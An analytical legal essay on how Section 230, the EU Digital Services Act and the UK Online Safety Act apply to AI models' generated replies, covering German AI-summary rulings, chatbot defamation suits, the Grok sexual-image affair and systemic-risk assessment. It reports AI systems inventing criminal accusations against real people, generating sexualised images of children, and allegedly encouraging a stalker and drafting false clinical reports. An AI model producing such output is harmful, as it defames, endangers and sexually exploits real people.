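No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies. As of February 2026, Baughman knew of no ruling that extended immunity to generated output, and in August Crowell & Moring still called the issue one "of first impression". Many claims about chatbots have gone ahead on other grounds, such as product liability in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Lawsuits over sexualised images made with Grok may force courts to decide the question, including one by three Tennessee teenagers described in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026). Even if a court applies Section 230 to a chatbot's replies, the provider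 may now get less protection from it, because the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that the section is a defence to liability and does not confer immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt strongly criticises that ruling.

### The European exemptions

The DSA has a separate liability exemption for each kind of intermediary. Article 4 protects a mere conduit that does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. Article 5 protects caching if, among other conditions, the provider leaves the information unmodified and acts promptly on learning that the original has been taken down. Article 6 protects a host that does not know about the illegal content, or that acts quickly after learning of it.

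All three exemptions cover only "information provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. That includes what a user types or uploads, but not a reply the provider's model composes. The UK's equivalent exemptions, in regulations from 2002, have the same limit.

Search engines are also an awkward fit for the exemptions. They copy most pages by crawling the web, without being asked by the pages' owners, so it is hard to say that a "recipient" provided the information. Under Recital 28, search engines can benefit from the exemptions to the extent that they qualify as conduits, caches or hosts, but the recital does not settle whether they do, so national courts have had to decide. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine does not have to act until it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that people need search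 engines to use the internet and that no operator could check every page in advance. The same uncertainty applies to ChatGPT because it is a designated search engine.

### Two German judgments on AI summaries

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on whether Google could rely on these protections for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 2026). A publishing house and its subsidiary had complained about the overview shown when someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes", said the company was known for dubious practices, listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers on what to do. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, mentioned neither claimant.

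The Munich court treated the AI overview as Google's own statement and held Google directly responsible for it. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasons. First, the overview evaluated and arranged the search results and presented them in new wording. Second, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Third, victims could be left without a remedy if Google had to act only on obvious violations, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusation that appeared in the overview.

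The judges also explained why the 2018 ruling did not apply. Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting their owners, and people can navigate the internet without overviews. Google argued that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overview was a complete statement in itself, like a newspaper headline, and that a chance to disprove a statement does not usually excuse whoever made it. It added that if readers had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google said.

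Google therefore could not rely on Article 6 or on the more lenient treatment of search engines. The court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment is not final, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. The court considered whether a provider's duty to check an overview might begin only when someone complains. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and a search after their first complaint had still produced a similar text. The order was also an injunction, which in German law requires no proof of fault, while damages would require at least negligence. Even a host protected by Article 6 can face an injunction, because Article 6(4) allows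 courts to order a provider to end an infringement.

Four days later, a Berlin court described the same Google feature differently. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a perfume company objected to AI summaries that named its brands alongside cheap imitations. The court rejected the claim, holding that reasonably attentive users would see the summaries as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create content of its own. It also found that Google did not steer the summaries' content, which depended on what third parties had published.

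Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach as closer to the traditional European distinction between content providers and intermediaries. The two outcomes are compatible, since the Berlin case depended on whether Google had used the trade marks in its own commercial communication and involved no complaint about an invented fact. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Munich judges attributed the output to Google because only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought Google had no decisive influence on the result. The Munich view is more convincing for invented accusations, because the Berlin reasoning would attribute them to third parties who never published them. It is even harder to argue that an assistant is showing search results when it answers without searching.

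### What a claimant still has to prove

A provider without immunity is not automatically liable. In the United States, a defamation claimant generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about the claimant to someone else, the defendant was at fault, and the statement caused harm, though the law presumes harm in some cases. To show fault, a private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

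In *Walters v. OpenAI*, radio host Mark Walters sued over ChatGPT output that falsely described him to a journalist as a party to a federal lawsuit who was accused of financial misconduct. The real court filing did not mention him, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. OpenAI argued that probabilistic output can never be a factual assertion, and that nothing had been published because ChatGPT was only "a private drafting tool".

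A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without relying on Section 230. It held that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed the company had been neither negligent nor malicious. The journalist neither believed ChatGPT's accusation against Walters nor published it, so Walters had no real harm to prove.

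The reasoning about fault is sound on those facts, but the reasoning about warnings should apply only narrowly. Providers advertise assistants as a way to get answers, and readers cannot tell from a general notice about mistakes which sentence is wrong. The Munich court rejected much the same argument about warnings. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger claim on harm than Walters had. It alleges that an AI Overview showed potential customers a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices.

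On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed another case to proceed. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, generated false statements accusing him of sexual assault and linking him to a white supremacist. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams decided the motion on ordinary defamation rules and left the new questions for later.

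One question is how to prove what a company knew about sentences that none of its employees wrote. Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and that the chatbot's replies confirmed it. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this theory of actual malice. The judge called it "sensational" but would not dismiss it before Google had disclosed any evidence. The theory looks weak because a model generates an account of its own programming in the same way as any other reply. Starbuck would have to argue that the model fabricated its claims about him but described its programming accurately. Complaints that a company received and ignored would be better evidence, since they show what its staff knew.

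### Five statements, from quotation to invention

Suppose a general assistant searches the web and quotes a defamatory newspaper article word for word. In the United States, this resembles ordinary search results, which courts continue to protect, as an Illinois court did for Google in October 2025. Chinmayi Sharma, a Fordham law professor quoted by Nolan, calls this use of AI "extractive" and thinks immunity often still applies. Text that the assistant adds around the quotation may not be protected. Goldman reports a Texas case in which a man who republished a news article under his own headline failed to establish immunity at an early stage. In the EU, the provider would have to argue for the same lenient treatment as a search engine, because the newspaper did not ask the assistant to store anything.

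A summary of the same article is harder to classify. If the summary is faithful, the falsehood came from the newspaper, and the provider has a good argument under the material-contribution test that it added nothing unlawful. If the summary changes "investigators questioned him" to "he was charged", the model has introduced the falsehood, like the editor who deletes "not". The Munich court's first ground, that the overview used its own words, would make Google liable even for a faithful summary. A higher court could uphold the judgment on the second ground alone, which would not make Google liable for such a summary.

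When a user asks an assistant to fix the grammar in an angry review of a builder, the accusation is the user's, and Section 230 should protect a provider that only corrected the language, but not one whose assistant changed "I think he overcharged me" to "he defrauds his customers". The DSA's hosting exemption fits both cases badly, because rewriting is not storage. There may be no claim until the user posts the result, since until then only the person who made the accusation has received it. OpenAI's description of a private drafting tool is therefore most persuasive here.

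A companion app that lets users write characters for one another combines hosted and generated text. If a user bases a character on a real teacher and includes a false allegation in the description, the description is that user's content, and both Section 230 and Article 6 of the DSA can protect the company that stores it. When the character chats with other users, the company's model writes the lines. A line that repeats the allegation arguably still comes from the user, but details the model invents resemble the advertising copy in *Bouck*, for which the scammers supplied only the inspiration. Ofcom considers such a character's output user-generated content under the OSA, but that view concerns regulatory duties, not who is liable to the teacher.

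In the most extreme case, the accusation appears on no web page and in no prompt, as Wolf River alleges and as the Munich court found. The provider then cannot attribute the accusation to a third party, and on the best reading of Section 230 and the DSA, neither protects the provider. The result can still differ by country. A German claimant seeking to stop the accusation need not prove fault, whereas an American seeking damages must, and an American public figure must prove actual malice.

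## Notice, removal and appeal when the content is a private reply

Most people who find a false or illegal statement about themselves online ask the service to take it down rather than go to court. The DSA's notice and action procedure covers these requests and also protects the person whose post the service removes. Legislators designed the procedure for posts and listings, and it works much less well for a reply that an assistant writes for one user.

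### How notice and action works

Suppose a post on a social network accuses a named builder of fraud. Article 16 of the DSA (final text from the Council of the European Union) requires the network to give anyone an easy electronic way to report it. The builder's notice should explain why he thinks the post is illegal, give its exact location, such as a URL, and confirm that he believes the notice is accurate. He must normally include his name and email address, though people reporting child sexual abuse material don't have to. The network must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay or bias, and tell him the result and how to challenge it. It must also disclose any use of automation.

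If a notice lets a diligent host recognise that a post is illegal "without a detailed legal examination", the host counts as knowing about that post and can lose its liability exemption by leaving it up.

If the network removes the post, Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons that gives the facts, the law or contract term the network relied on, and the ways to appeal. The same applies if the network demotes the post, stops payments for it or suspends the author's account.

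Whoever loses, builder or author, then has at least six months to complain to the network free of charge under Article 20. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so it cannot be fully automated. Article 21 also lets either of them take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case, and charges users little or nothing. Its decision is not binding, and the user can still go to court.

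Under Article 22, platforms must first deal with notices from "trusted flaggers", a status national regulators give to organisations that have expertise in finding illegal content and are independent of the platforms. Under Article 23, platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and stop processing notices from people who frequently send unfounded ones.

### Which of these duties bind an assistant

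Articles 16 to 18 bind only hosting services. Articles 20 to 23 bind only online platforms, and most small companies are exempt from them. Being a search engine does not trigger either set of duties, so ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine does not settle whether OpenAI must follow them. The Irish Times gave the removal of illegal content as an example of what designation requires. A very large search engine must reduce the risk of spreading such content, but the duty to process individual notices applies only to hosting services. OpenAI offers an Article 16 form anyway, with good reason, because users can publish custom GPTs.

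Even for a host, the procedure may not cover generated replies. Article 16 refers to "specific items of information" without specifying who supplied them, so a complainant could argue that it includes a reply stored in someone's chat history. But hosting is defined as storing what users provide, which weakens that argument. Article 17 is clearer. It requires reasons only for restrictions on information that a user provided, so a company doesn't have to give anyone a statement under that article when it blocks its own model's reply.

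The UK's Online Safety Act (OSA) has a similar problem. It requires user-to-user services to let people report illegal content and to remove it. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026) doubts that these duties reach private chats with an AI, even on a regulated service, because the Act covers only content that another user may encounter. Ofcom takes a broader view of characters that users build for one another. This is reasonable, because the person chatting with such a character is "another user" from its creator's point of view, but the argument does not apply to a persona the company made itself.

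### Where the procedure breaks down

Now suppose that a general assistant, rather than a post, falsely tells someone that the builder was convicted of fraud. The builder will probably never find out. The person who asked may believe the claim, hire someone else and see no reason to report anything. If that person asked for the falsehood in order to harass the builder, reporting it would expose their own misconduct. A user harmed by the reply itself, such as a teenager whose companion persona encourages self-harm, could report it but may not be well enough to do so.

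If the builder does hear about the reply, he has no URL to put in his notice. He can send a screenshot and the question that produced it, but the same question may get a different answer next time. If the false claim appears in 2% of replies, someone who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. Yet if 10,000 people ask once each, about 200 will read that the builder is a criminal. An employee who checks the builder's complaint by trying the question a few times could honestly report finding nothing wrong.

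Deleting the reply would achieve little, because the one person who could see it has already read it and the model stays the same.

The notice procedure is also much weaker against a provider that has no liability exemption for its model's statements. A social network takes notices seriously partly because it can lose its exemption if it ignores one, but such a provider does not face that risk. A notice may still help a claimant who has to prove fault in court.

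### What a provider can change instead

A provider that wants to help the builder has several options, none of them equivalent to removing a post.

The quickest remedy is to change the assistant's hidden instructions, for example by telling it not to accuse private individuals of crimes without a source. This can improve many replies at once, but models do not follow instructions perfectly. Adding an instruction about one builder is also wasteful, because the model would process it in every conversation.

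An output filter checks each reply before or while the user sees it. Filters are most useful for material that can be recognised from the content alone, such as sexual images of children. They are much worse at detecting false claims, because "was convicted of fraud" looks the same whether or not it is true. A filter strict enough to catch every false accusation would also block a lot of accurate reporting.

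Blocking the builder's name is cruder but more reliable. If the software stops any reply that contains the name, the assistant cannot defame him by name. But the filter also blocks answers to customers who ask about his work, and replies about other people with the same name. Someone with a real fraud conviction would also have good reason to request a block.

Retraining comes closest to correcting the cause of an error because it can change what the model tends to write. But it is slow and expensive, may reduce the error without eliminating it, and can alter unrelated answers. It also doesn't address a false claim that the assistant finds on a web page, which has to be fixed by excluding or correcting the source.

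Suspending an account makes sense if the user is using the assistant to harass the builder, though that person can open another account or switch to another company's assistant. It doesn't help if the model invents the conviction in replies to ordinary customers, because suspension doesn't change the model.

A notice procedure for assistants could combine these measures with testing. The complainant would supply the question, the date and a copy of the reply, and the provider would run the question many times before and after making a change. If none of 300 runs after the change repeated the disputed claim, the provider could be about 95% confident that it now appears in fewer than 1% of replies to that question. Other wordings of the question would need their own tests. Trusted flaggers could prepare such tests for whole categories of error, which would use their expertise better than reporting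 replies one at a time. The Munich court's injunction against Google already works somewhat like this, since it leaves Google to find the technical means of complying.

### Refusals and suspended accounts

Article 17 protects users from unexplained removals, and an assistant's refusal to answer can feel much the same to the user. The article covers suspension of a service "in whole or in part" because of something the user supplied, so a user could argue that refusing a prompt qualifies. That argument is weak when the assistant will still answer the next question. Article 14 supports a stronger argument because it binds every intermediary. It requires providers to apply their restrictions on users' information objectively and proportionately, with due regard to freedom of expression, but it does not give anyone an individual appeal.

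There is a good case for telling users why an assistant refused a request. The refusal may result from the law, company policy or a filter's mistake, and the user usually can't tell which. A nurse who asks about lethal doses may need the answer. Mistakes by a few companies can also affect what millions of people can find out. But a refusal doesn't remove anyone's speech, and the nurse can immediately rephrase the question or try another assistant. Detailed reasons would also help people get around safeguards, and a full appeal for every refusal would be unmanageable.

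A short label naming the rule behind a refusal and a button for reporting mistakes would meet most of the need for notice and appeal, provided the company also published how often its refusals turned out to be wrong. The label should come from the software that applied the rule, because an explanation written by the model may give a plausible reason unrelated to the actual cause.

Suspending an account is more serious because the user may lose years of conversations, a paid subscription or, on a companion app, what feels like a relationship. Giving reasons and offering human review are as appropriate here as on a social network, and Articles 17 and 20 could apply almost unchanged if the provider is a host and a platform. Reviewers also need to consider people other than the account holder, since wrongly restoring an account can endanger them.

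### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children, with a short prompt. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

The affair is a boundary case because a model generated the images on request, as an assistant does, but they then appeared on a social network. Once an image was on X, it had a web address, and the victim or anyone else who saw it could report it. Notice and action therefore applied, but only after the harm had begun, and another user could produce a new image from the same photograph in seconds. Images that users kept to themselves never went through this procedure.

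Both regulators looked at more than removal. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January 2026 under sections 9 to 12 and 20 to 22 of the OSA. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), these sections cover risk assessments and safety duties for illegal content and for children, as well as reporting and complaints. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) adds that section 22 concerns privacy and freedom of expression. It also notes that X has since taken measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images.

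The investigation covers Grok on X but not the standalone Grok app. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test Grok on X with their own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Such testing lets a regulator examine what a model will produce without waiting for complaints.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, but this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom made no finding on X's duties to protect children and may return to them. It had not issued a provisional decision on illegal content, and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

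The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. It concerns X's systemic-risk duties under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before deploying Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not announced an outcome.

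Regulators can measure moderation more easily for ordinary posts than for private replies. In May, Ofcom accepted commitments from X on how it handles reports of illegal hate and terror content. X's first quarterly report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had doubts about how effectively X takes down illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. Regulators would learn little from review times for a standalone image generator whose users don't want to report what they made.

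A newer EU rule applies when content is generated. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers need adequate safeguards, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new provisions when it has not vigorously enforced the ones it has. Her criticism of slow enforcement is fair, but the ban also covers images that nobody posts and providers with no connection to a very large platform.

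### Scanning private conversations

To detect abuse, software and sometimes staff usually read what users type. Article 8 of the DSA bars governments from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity, but it does not give users a right to keep their conversations from being read. Article 7 lets intermediaries search for illegal content voluntarily without losing their liability exemption for that reason alone. Users who object have to rely mainly on data protection law.

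Article 8 also protects only intermediaries, so the provider of a companion app that falls outside the DSA could not invoke it. For an assistant that does qualify, Article 8 forbids a rule that the provider must search every prompt for signs of crime, but a rule that it must screen its own model's output is hard to describe as monitoring users' information. In practice the two overlap, because a filter often has to process the prompt to assess the reply. Recital 30 does not rule out monitoring "in a specific case", which could include a court order concerning one account.

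Article 18 requires a host to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The article does not cover users who are a danger only to themselves, unless there is also a suspected crime.

Pressure for wider duties to warn has grown since a school shooting in Canada. According to press reports that Rei-Anderson cites, OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the attacker's account, and the company had suspended it for "furtherance of violent activities" without telling the Canadian authorities. Canada's AI minister summoned the company to explain. Because OpenAI had already flagged the account, a duty to warn would not have required more scanning in this case.

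Compulsory scanning of everyone is harder to justify. If a service had ten million users, 100 of whom were planning violence, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would flag 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, including novelists and people describing their fears. Staff would have to read all the flagged conversations to tell the two groups apart. Rei-Anderson warns that monitoring duties could compromise privacy. Users who fear a call to the police may also stop confiding in an assistant about anything serious.

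A warning can also come from outside, as a California case shows. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. According to her complaint, it also wrote false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that she also alleges OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons". A member of the safety team allegedly reviewed the account the next day, decided the suspension was a mistake and restored access, although the chats named people he was targeting.

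The complaint also alleges that the woman sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and that the company did not act on it. OpenAI says it suspended the man on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Whichever account is right, a procedure limited to specific items of content would have suited her badly, because she could report the documents he circulated but could not see the conversations that produced them. She needed a way to report a dangerous user and to challenge the company if it did nothing. Article 20 gives people who report content to online platforms a right to challenge the platform's failure to act.

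On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. The emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. It gave her access to evidence that only the man and the company had held, but locking his ChatGPT account could not stop him from using another company's assistant.

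## Assessing systemic risk across millions of private conversations

Notices and appeals deal with one item or one account at a time. The DSA also requires the largest services to look for and reduce patterns of harm across the whole service, even if nobody has complained. This duty suits assistants better, because their faults recur in conversations that outsiders cannot see. But legislators wrote it with public feeds and search results in mind, and it is unclear how much of an assistant it covers.

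### What Article 34 covers

Article 34 of the DSA, as the European Union adopted it, requires providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU. The risks may come from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", or from the way people use it. The DSA does not define "systemic risk". CMPF, a media research centre at the European University Institute, notes that the term generally means a risk that affects society at large. Article 34 lists four groups:

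- the dissemination of illegal content through the service
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism, children's rights and consumer protection
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being

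The effects can be "actual or foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for harm to occur before assessing them. It must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. Recital 79 suggests considering whether an effect could reach many people and how hard it would be to reverse.

Article 34(2) requires providers to examine five factors, which PPC Land's *Systemic risk* summarises as recommender design, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data practices. The list plainly describes a social network, but its first item also includes "any other relevant algorithmic system", which is broad enough to cover a language model. Providers must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example by bots, and differences between regions and languages.

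### The annual cycle

A provider's first assessment is due on the day the extra duties start to apply. The provider must repeat it at least once a year, and also before deploying any functionality likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

Article 35 then requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It may have to change the design of the service or add age checks and parental controls. It must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights. An assistant that refused every conversation about suicide would never give dangerous advice about it, but would also turn away bereaved relatives and people looking for help.

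Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks the provider's compliance at least once a year. The provider pays for the audit and, as Olaizola Rosenblat points out, chooses the auditor. It must also set up a compliance function separate from the rest of its operations, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The provider sends the assessments and audit reports to the Commission and the national regulator, and later publishes them.

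The duty to reassess before a critical change could be demanding for providers of assistants. Slaughter and May (2026) observe that generative AI changes quickly through model updates and new features, and that providers have little guidance on how to assess it. The word "functionalities" most naturally describes features such as voice or memory, so a company could argue that a new version of the same model does not count as one. That would be a poor reading for assistants, because a new model can respond differently to a suicidal user even if the interface stays the same.

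### What the first assessments contained

Nineteen services published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024, the earliest of which dated from 2023. According to the Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), TikTok's assessment considered some risks to well-being and described its Daily Screen Time tool, which lets minors and parents set a limit on use. Neither the assessment nor the audit examined whether the tool worked. Documents later released in American litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected time-management tools to do little about harmful use by minors.

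An assistant's provider could easily repeat this mistake. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. An assessment that listed the reminders as a mitigation would be of little use unless it also reported how often people took a break after seeing one.

The Knight Georgetown Institute found that many of the assessments focused on what users post and neglected the service's design. Snap devoted seven pages to physical and mental well-being but did not consider how disappearing messages, or a feature that recommended adults to minors, might contribute to the risks. YouTube did better by asking whether its design could lead to behavioural addiction in children, but it did not show whether its time limits reduced that risk. The institute also found few specific metrics and little consistency, because each company and auditor largely chose its own methods.

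Official reports have not yet supplied a common method for assessing systemic risk. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and of best practices for reducing them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely a descriptive compilation. In the second, published in July, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) again declined to call any measure a "best" or even "good" practice, and stated that nothing in the report was guidance on compliance. It mentioned concerns about the effects of AI chatbots on minors' mental well-being and the chatbots' role in spreading child sexual abuse material.

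The Commission has nevertheless begun to punish inadequate assessments. According to PPC Land, it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026, two years after designating it, for failing to assess the systemic risks of illegal products.

### Whether harm has to spread

On a social network, systemic harm often comes from a false claim or a violent video that users share until millions have seen it. A private reply does not spread this way. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT has no followers or reposting and writes each answer for one person. They still consider its risks comparable to those of platforms, because it can produce illegal instructions on demand, in a confident tone and at the user's level of understanding.

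Article 34 mentions dissemination only in the first group, illegal content. A company could argue that a model does not "disseminate" instructions for fraud by writing them for one person, although Lorente and Gardhouse note that Recital 80 also covers illegal activities. Their claim that such replies closely mirror amplification goes too far, because amplification shows material to people who never looked for it, whereas a model that helps fraudsters is responding to their requests.

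The other three groups concern negative effects, whether or not anything spreads. The Commission seems to read them this way too. Its July 2026 preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook concerned addictive design, which can harm a person who never shares a post.

A more fundamental objection is that many individual harms do not add up to a systemic one. Many people scald themselves with kettles, for example, but that does not make kettles a systemic risk. In finance, a risk is systemic when the failure of one bank can bring down others. If a chatbot encourages one user's delusions, that user does not pass them on to the next. On this view, each user has suffered a separate consumer harm, for which product liability and consumer law offer remedies.

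This account fits the DSA badly, though it is a reasonable reading of the word "systemic". Article 34 includes consumer protection among the fundamental rights at risk, so a consumer harm can also be part of a systemic risk. The Temu fine supports this interpretation, since the harm from dangerous toys falls on individual children.

Individual remedies also fail when the effect on each person is too small to notice. Lorente and Gardhouse worry that an assistant's single coherent answer discourages people from comparing sources. Suppose an assistant described one party's tax policy slightly more favourably than another's. Few voters would notice, and none would have a claim worth bringing, but the effect across tens of millions of conversations could matter in a close election. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) similarly argues that mitigating psychological harm at the individual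 level is not really feasible, but that regulation can try to limit it.

The kettle example shows that the number of harms alone is a weak test of systemic risk. A better test is whether the harms share a cause that the provider controls, such as a faulty switch in every kettle rather than careless pouring.

### Why one model's errors are correlated

An assistant's users share a source of risk, because the same model, with the same training and instructions, writes replies to all of them. If 100,000 people in distress each consulted a different adviser instead, and each adviser independently had a 1% chance of giving dangerous advice, about 1,000 people would receive it. The total would usually fall between 940 and 1,060.

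If all 100,000 people instead consult one model, and each update has a 1% chance of making it give dangerous advice to everyone, the average is still 1,000 people harmed per update. But that average would come from roughly one update in a hundred harming all 100,000 people, while the rest harm nobody. A real assistant falls between the two cases because its replies vary with chance, the conversation and stored memory.

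OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how much one update can change a model's replies. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The previous version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 27% of them, and the new version in 92%. The rate rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these scores do not describe ordinary use. It estimated that the update cut undesirable replies in recent real traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject.

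In this case the change improved the model, and it reached users of the default model all at once. A social network cannot correct its users' posts this way. But an update that made the model worse would reach the same people just as quickly, which is a strong argument that major model updates should require a new assessment.

These tests also measure the service's behaviour before and after a change, which the early platform assessments did not do. OpenAI has said it will test for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide before future releases. An auditor could repeat such tests without reading anyone's private conversations. The results would still depend on what counts as a good reply, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

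### How many people might be at risk

OpenAI published estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The percentages are tiny, but the user base is not. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* worked out what the rates meant in people: 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI now reports about 1.2 billion weekly users. If the rates had stayed the same, the weekly totals would be:

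| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | 800 million users | 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows cannot be added together because some users appear in more than one. The user count is also uncertain. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI acknowledges in its own study that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

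Detection error matters more. OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful proportion of the unsafe conversations. It gave no error rates with its estimates, so the rates below are invented to show how sensitive the result is to them.

Suppose the detector flags 0.15% of users and nobody has corrected this figure for errors. Some of the flagged users really are planning suicide, and the rest are false alarms. The true share is then:

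true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the detection rate is the proportion of users at risk whom the system finds, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of all other users whom it wrongly flags. With 1.2 billion users, the number of people really showing signs of suicidal planning would be:

| False-alarm rate | Detector finds 80% of cases | Detector finds 50% of cases |
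|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 million | 3.6 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.5 million | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 750,000 | 1.2 million |

The same flagged share could therefore mean anywhere from 750,000 to 3.6 million people. In the lowest case, two thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms, even though the detector wrongly flags only one person in a thousand. If an assessment gave the flagged share without these error rates, a regulator could not judge the size of the problem.

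These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the people counted would have been in distress anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. To estimate harm, OpenAI would also have to know how often a reply made things worse. If that happened to 1% of 1.8 million people, the weekly total would be 18,000; at 0.01%, it would be 180. An assessment should include both the number of people harmed and the number helped.

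Providers can learn more from private conversations than how often problems occur. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 31,222 conversations with an AI model in which users showed moderate or severe signs of vulnerability, working from 562 descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Relationship and mental health problems were the most common. Most conversations contained no explicit sign of self-harm, but a notable number included passive suicidal thoughts. A provider could use the same approach to find patterns that its existing categories miss.

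### Why the global rates do not fit the EU figure

Applying the 0.15% rate of users with signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT's 185.6 million monthly search users in the EU gives an incorrect estimate of about 278,000 people, because the rate and the user count describe different groups.

The rate is weekly and the user count is monthly. If 100,000 people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the total over four weeks could range from 100,000, if they are the same people every time, to 400,000, if they are all different. A monthly count also includes more occasional users than a weekly one, and they may be more or less likely to be in distress than regular users.

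The rate is also global. Age, health care and the use of ChatGPT differ between countries, and a detector may work less well in Estonian than in English. Finally, the rate covers all users, while the EU figure covers only people who used search. The EU figure would include someone who asks ChatGPT for train times and later confides in it about suicide, but it could miss someone who only confides in it, because that conversation may never trigger a search. OpenAI warns that it calculated the EU figure solely for DSA compliance and that nobody should use it for other purposes.

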